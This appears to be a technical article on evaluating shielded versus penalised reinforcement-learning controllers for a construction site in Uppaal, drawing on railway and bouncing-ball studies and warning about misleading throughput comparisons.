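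- **A shielded strategy**, trained within the shield, shows the time with no permitted violations.

The machines, distances, target and consequences of a violation, such as a repair of a fixed length, must stay the same throughout. Every learner should observe the same variables, use the same number of training runs and train with several random seeds. The engineer then tests each finished strategy on new runs, with queries such as `Pr[<=5000; 4000](<> breached) under fast` for violations and `E[<=5000; 4000](max: used) under fast` for time.

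The pile example shows what the results could look like. The values below are exact and assume that a collision ends the mission and that no time is counted after it.

| Strategy | Time per completed mission | Average time over all runs | Missions with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 150.5 | 95 | 63% |
| Cost only | 100 | 43 | 87% |
| Penalty of 100 | 126 | 50 | 78% |
| Penalty of 250 | 200 | 200 | 0% |
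| Limit of 5% | 197.5 | 188 | 5% |
| Shield | 200 | 200 | 0% |

The shield lowers throughput by adding 100 time units to a completed mission, compared with the cost-only strategy. Accepting a 5% risk of collision saves only 2.5 of those units, which is not worth the risk at most sites. The average saving over all runs is larger, at 12 units, mostly because it includes missions that ended early when the vehicle crashed.

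A sensor that detects whether the other machine is close would help far more than a looser limit, because it reduces the loss from 100 time units to 20.

The time per completed mission ignores failed runs. If long missions fail more often, the completed ones are mostly short, and a reckless strategy looks faster than it is. The engineer should therefore always report the share of completed missions as well.

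### A shield for the construction site

The shielded strategy is the hardest to produce for this site because Uppaal's exact game solver cannot handle clocks whose rates change if those clocks affect what the machines may do. The battery levels are clocks of this kind. The cruise-control model avoided a similar problem by using whole-number approximations.

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents another option, a tool that adds a query starting with `acontrol`. In this query, the engineer lists the variables that matter for safety, with a range and a number of cells for each. The tool then computes a sampled shield on the resulting grid. It also accepts models in which the time between decisions varies, as it does on a construction site.

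For the bouncing ball, which has two continuous variables, the grid had 1.43 million cells and the shield took 218 seconds to compute. The site has at least five such variables: three battery levels, the pile and the transporter's load. Dividing each into 50 intervals would give more than 300 million cells for every combination of locations. An engineer would need a much coarser grid or separate shields for the contracts. The pile contract, for example, depends mainly on where the digger and the loader are.

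Brorholt and colleagues tested their sampled shields and found no unsafe runs in 10,000 for any of their four models, which puts the risk of an unsafe run at no more than 0.053% with 99% confidence.

Their complete example, in which a ball must be kept moving by hitting it, follows the same pattern as the proposed comparison. A strategy that only minimizes cost never hits the ball, so its cost is zero, but the ball came to rest in all 10,000 test runs. A strategy trained within the shield averaged 34.6 hits in 120 seconds and kept the ball moving in all 10,000 runs. Choosing randomly within the shield was also safe but hit the ball more often than necessary.

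The difference of 34.6 hits does not usefully measure what is given up for safety, because the cost-only strategy does not perform the task at all. An equivalent strategy on the construction site would save battery power by leaving the machines parked. The cost-only strategy is a meaningful baseline only if it is required to move the material.

An untrained shield also chooses at random among the actions it allows. *CommonUppRoad* (2024), a framework for planning the motion of autonomous vehicles in Uppaal, points out that a permissive safe strategy can include inefficient actions. Comparing an untrained shield with a trained cost-only strategy would therefore attribute the effects of poor decisions to the safety requirement.

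### Pitfalls in published comparisons

Several recent studies compare safe learners on the same tasks. They used neural networks rather than Q-tables, but their experimental designs apply to both.

Yun and colleagues trained all their methods with the same rewards, starting states and seeds. They also started the penalised quadrotor controllers from one that could already follow the path, because poor early exploration could otherwise have made the penalties look worse than they were.

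A constrained learner may also fail for reasons unrelated to the limit. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeated its comparison with a looser limit of 0.5 because two established constrained learners seemed to struggle with small limits. Even then, neither learner converged within a million steps in four of the environments. In two others, one learner reached roughly the best permitted result, but much more slowly than the shielded learner. An engineer who stopped training too early would attribute the poor result to the safety requirement rather than to slow learning.

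A low violation rate can also mean that the controller is not doing its task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated agent to reach a goal on a city map without entering a military zone or driving into pedestrians. Its shield learns to estimate the safety of a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next intersection, while an older type of shield checks only the next step.

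On a large map, the learner with the older shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. An unshielded learner, a constrained learner and the learners with the new shield all reached it reliably, and all of them chose whole manoeuvres. When the new shield learned its safety estimates during training, it reduced violations by 87% compared with the unshielded learner and by 83% compared with the constrained one. When it learned them beforehand, there were almost no violations.

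On a smaller map where the agent sometimes repeated its previous move by accident, all the methods came close to the best possible reward, so safety reduced reward very little. The new shield led to 75% fewer violations than the older one, or 98% fewer with estimates learned beforehand. Ascari and colleagues counted violations during training, but the site manager needs the violation rate of the finished strategy.

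### A train that must stay within its limit

A railway study illustrates the recommended order, which is to build a shield first and then learn the strategy. *SOS* (2019) describes this as the standard workflow in Uppaal Stratego.

Railways traditionally divide a track into fixed blocks and allow one train in each. A block has to be long enough for the worst-case braking distance, even if the trains are moving slowly. In a moving-block system, each train reports its position continuously, and a control centre replies with a movement authority, the point up to which the train may travel. Trains can then follow each other more closely.

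*Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in a Moving Block Railway System* (Basile, ter Beek and Legay, 2020) models one train and one control centre. In each cycle the train moves forward one unit or stays where it is. Messages arrive after random delays, so a new movement authority can come late, and the train fails if it passes the end of its current one. In the main experiment, an authority covers 5 units and the destination is 20 units away.

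Without a strategy, the train passed its limit in about 12% of 33,952 simulated runs. Uppaal Stratego computed a safe strategy in about 7 seconds, and an exhaustive check confirmed that the train could not pass the limit under this strategy. The strategy did not guarantee arrival, because a train that never leaves also stays within its limit. With random choices among the safe actions, the train arrived within 500 time units in 96% to 97% of runs. Basile and colleagues then used learning to minimise arrival time within the safe strategy.

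They repeated the experiment with shorter and longer authorities. Each average time comes from 10,000 runs.

| Length of authority | Failures without a strategy | Time without a strategy | Time, safe with random choice | Time, safe and learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18–19% | 402.9 | 346.7 | 338.5 |
| 5 | 11.7–12.7% | 377.2 | 338.5 | 331.4 |
| 10 | 11.2–12.2% | 374.5 | 337.1 | 329.8 |

With an authority of 5 units, the safe strategy appears to make the train 10% faster before any learning, mostly because of how the study measures time. The study counts a failed train as taking 700 time units, the full length of the simulation. Excluding failed runs, trains without a strategy took roughly 332 time units on average, slightly less than with the safe strategy and random choices, and about the same as with the learned strategy.

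Counting a failure as 700 time units is reasonable if a failed train blocks the line for that long, but this choice can reverse the ranking of strategies. If each collision at the pile counted as 700 time units, the cost-only strategy would average 620 time units per mission, while always waiting would still take 200.

The study does not include a strategy trained for speed without the shield, so it does not measure throughput loss either. Such a strategy might be fairly safe, because the clock keeps running after a failure, which would create a strong incentive to avoid one. At the pile, the clock stops after a failure, which creates the opposite incentive.

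The table also shows that throughput depends on whether the engineer measures it for one train or for the whole line. Longer authorities let a single train arrive slightly sooner, but they keep trains further apart, so fewer trains can use the line. Basile and colleagues consider an authority of 5 units satisfactory because doubling it saved less than 2 time units. On a construction site, minimising the loader's waiting time could similarly slow the whole site.

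Exact synthesis was possible only for a small model, so Basile and colleagues had to simplify an earlier version considerably. With authorities of 10 units, doubling the distance to the destination made the tool run out of memory on a 16 GB laptop.

### When safety costs little

For a given model and objective, a safety requirement cannot improve the best achievable result, because it only removes strategies. If a safe strategy is faster than an unrestricted one in a test, either the unrestricted strategy was not the best one, or the two measurements treat violations differently.

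Suppose that each collision at the pile stops the vehicle for a repair, after which the mission continues. Entering at every visit causes 2 collisions per mission on average, so the average mission takes 100 time units plus the time for two repairs. Always waiting takes 200 time units, which is faster if a repair takes more than 50. With repairs of 100 time units, for example, entering takes 300 on average. A cost-only learner would then choose to wait even without a safety requirement, provided that the modeller has included the repairs.

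Some of the construction-site contracts prevent delays. A machine with an empty battery can stop the others, a full transporter that stays at the pile blocks the next load, and two machines waiting for the charger do no work. A good time-minimising strategy would avoid many of these delays anyway, so these contracts should reduce throughput only slightly.

The pile contract is different because it forbids two useful activities, digging and loading, from happening at the same time. Suppose for each transporter load, the digger needs *D* time units at the pile, the loader needs *L*, and the transporter needs *H* to drive to the dump and back. If digging and loading may overlap, a cycle takes the longer of *D* and *L* + *H*. Otherwise, it takes *L* plus the longer of *D* and *H*.

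With *D* = 4, *L* = 3 and *H* = 12, both cycles take 15 time units because the digger finishes its work while the transporter is away. If the dump is close and *H* is only 2, the contract lengthens the cycle from 5 to 7 time units and reduces throughput by 29%. The contract reduces throughput only when the transporter's trip is shorter than the digging. In the June study the transporter still had idle periods, so its trips may not always have been the bottleneck, and the pile contract could have reduced throughput somewhat.

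Enforcing a safety requirement can also help a learner find a better strategy. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a controller decides how long to wait before its next update, and longer intervals save communication. One version has a safety mechanism that overrides dangerous decisions, and another uses a penalty that adjusts itself to meet a limit. On three simulated tasks, the best penalised controllers scored 21% to 52% lower than the version with the override on the paper's measure of interval length. One of them broke the safety limit up to 35% of the time, while the version with the override never did. According to the paper, the penalised learner chooses short intervals to guard against danger, while the learner with the override can choose long ones.
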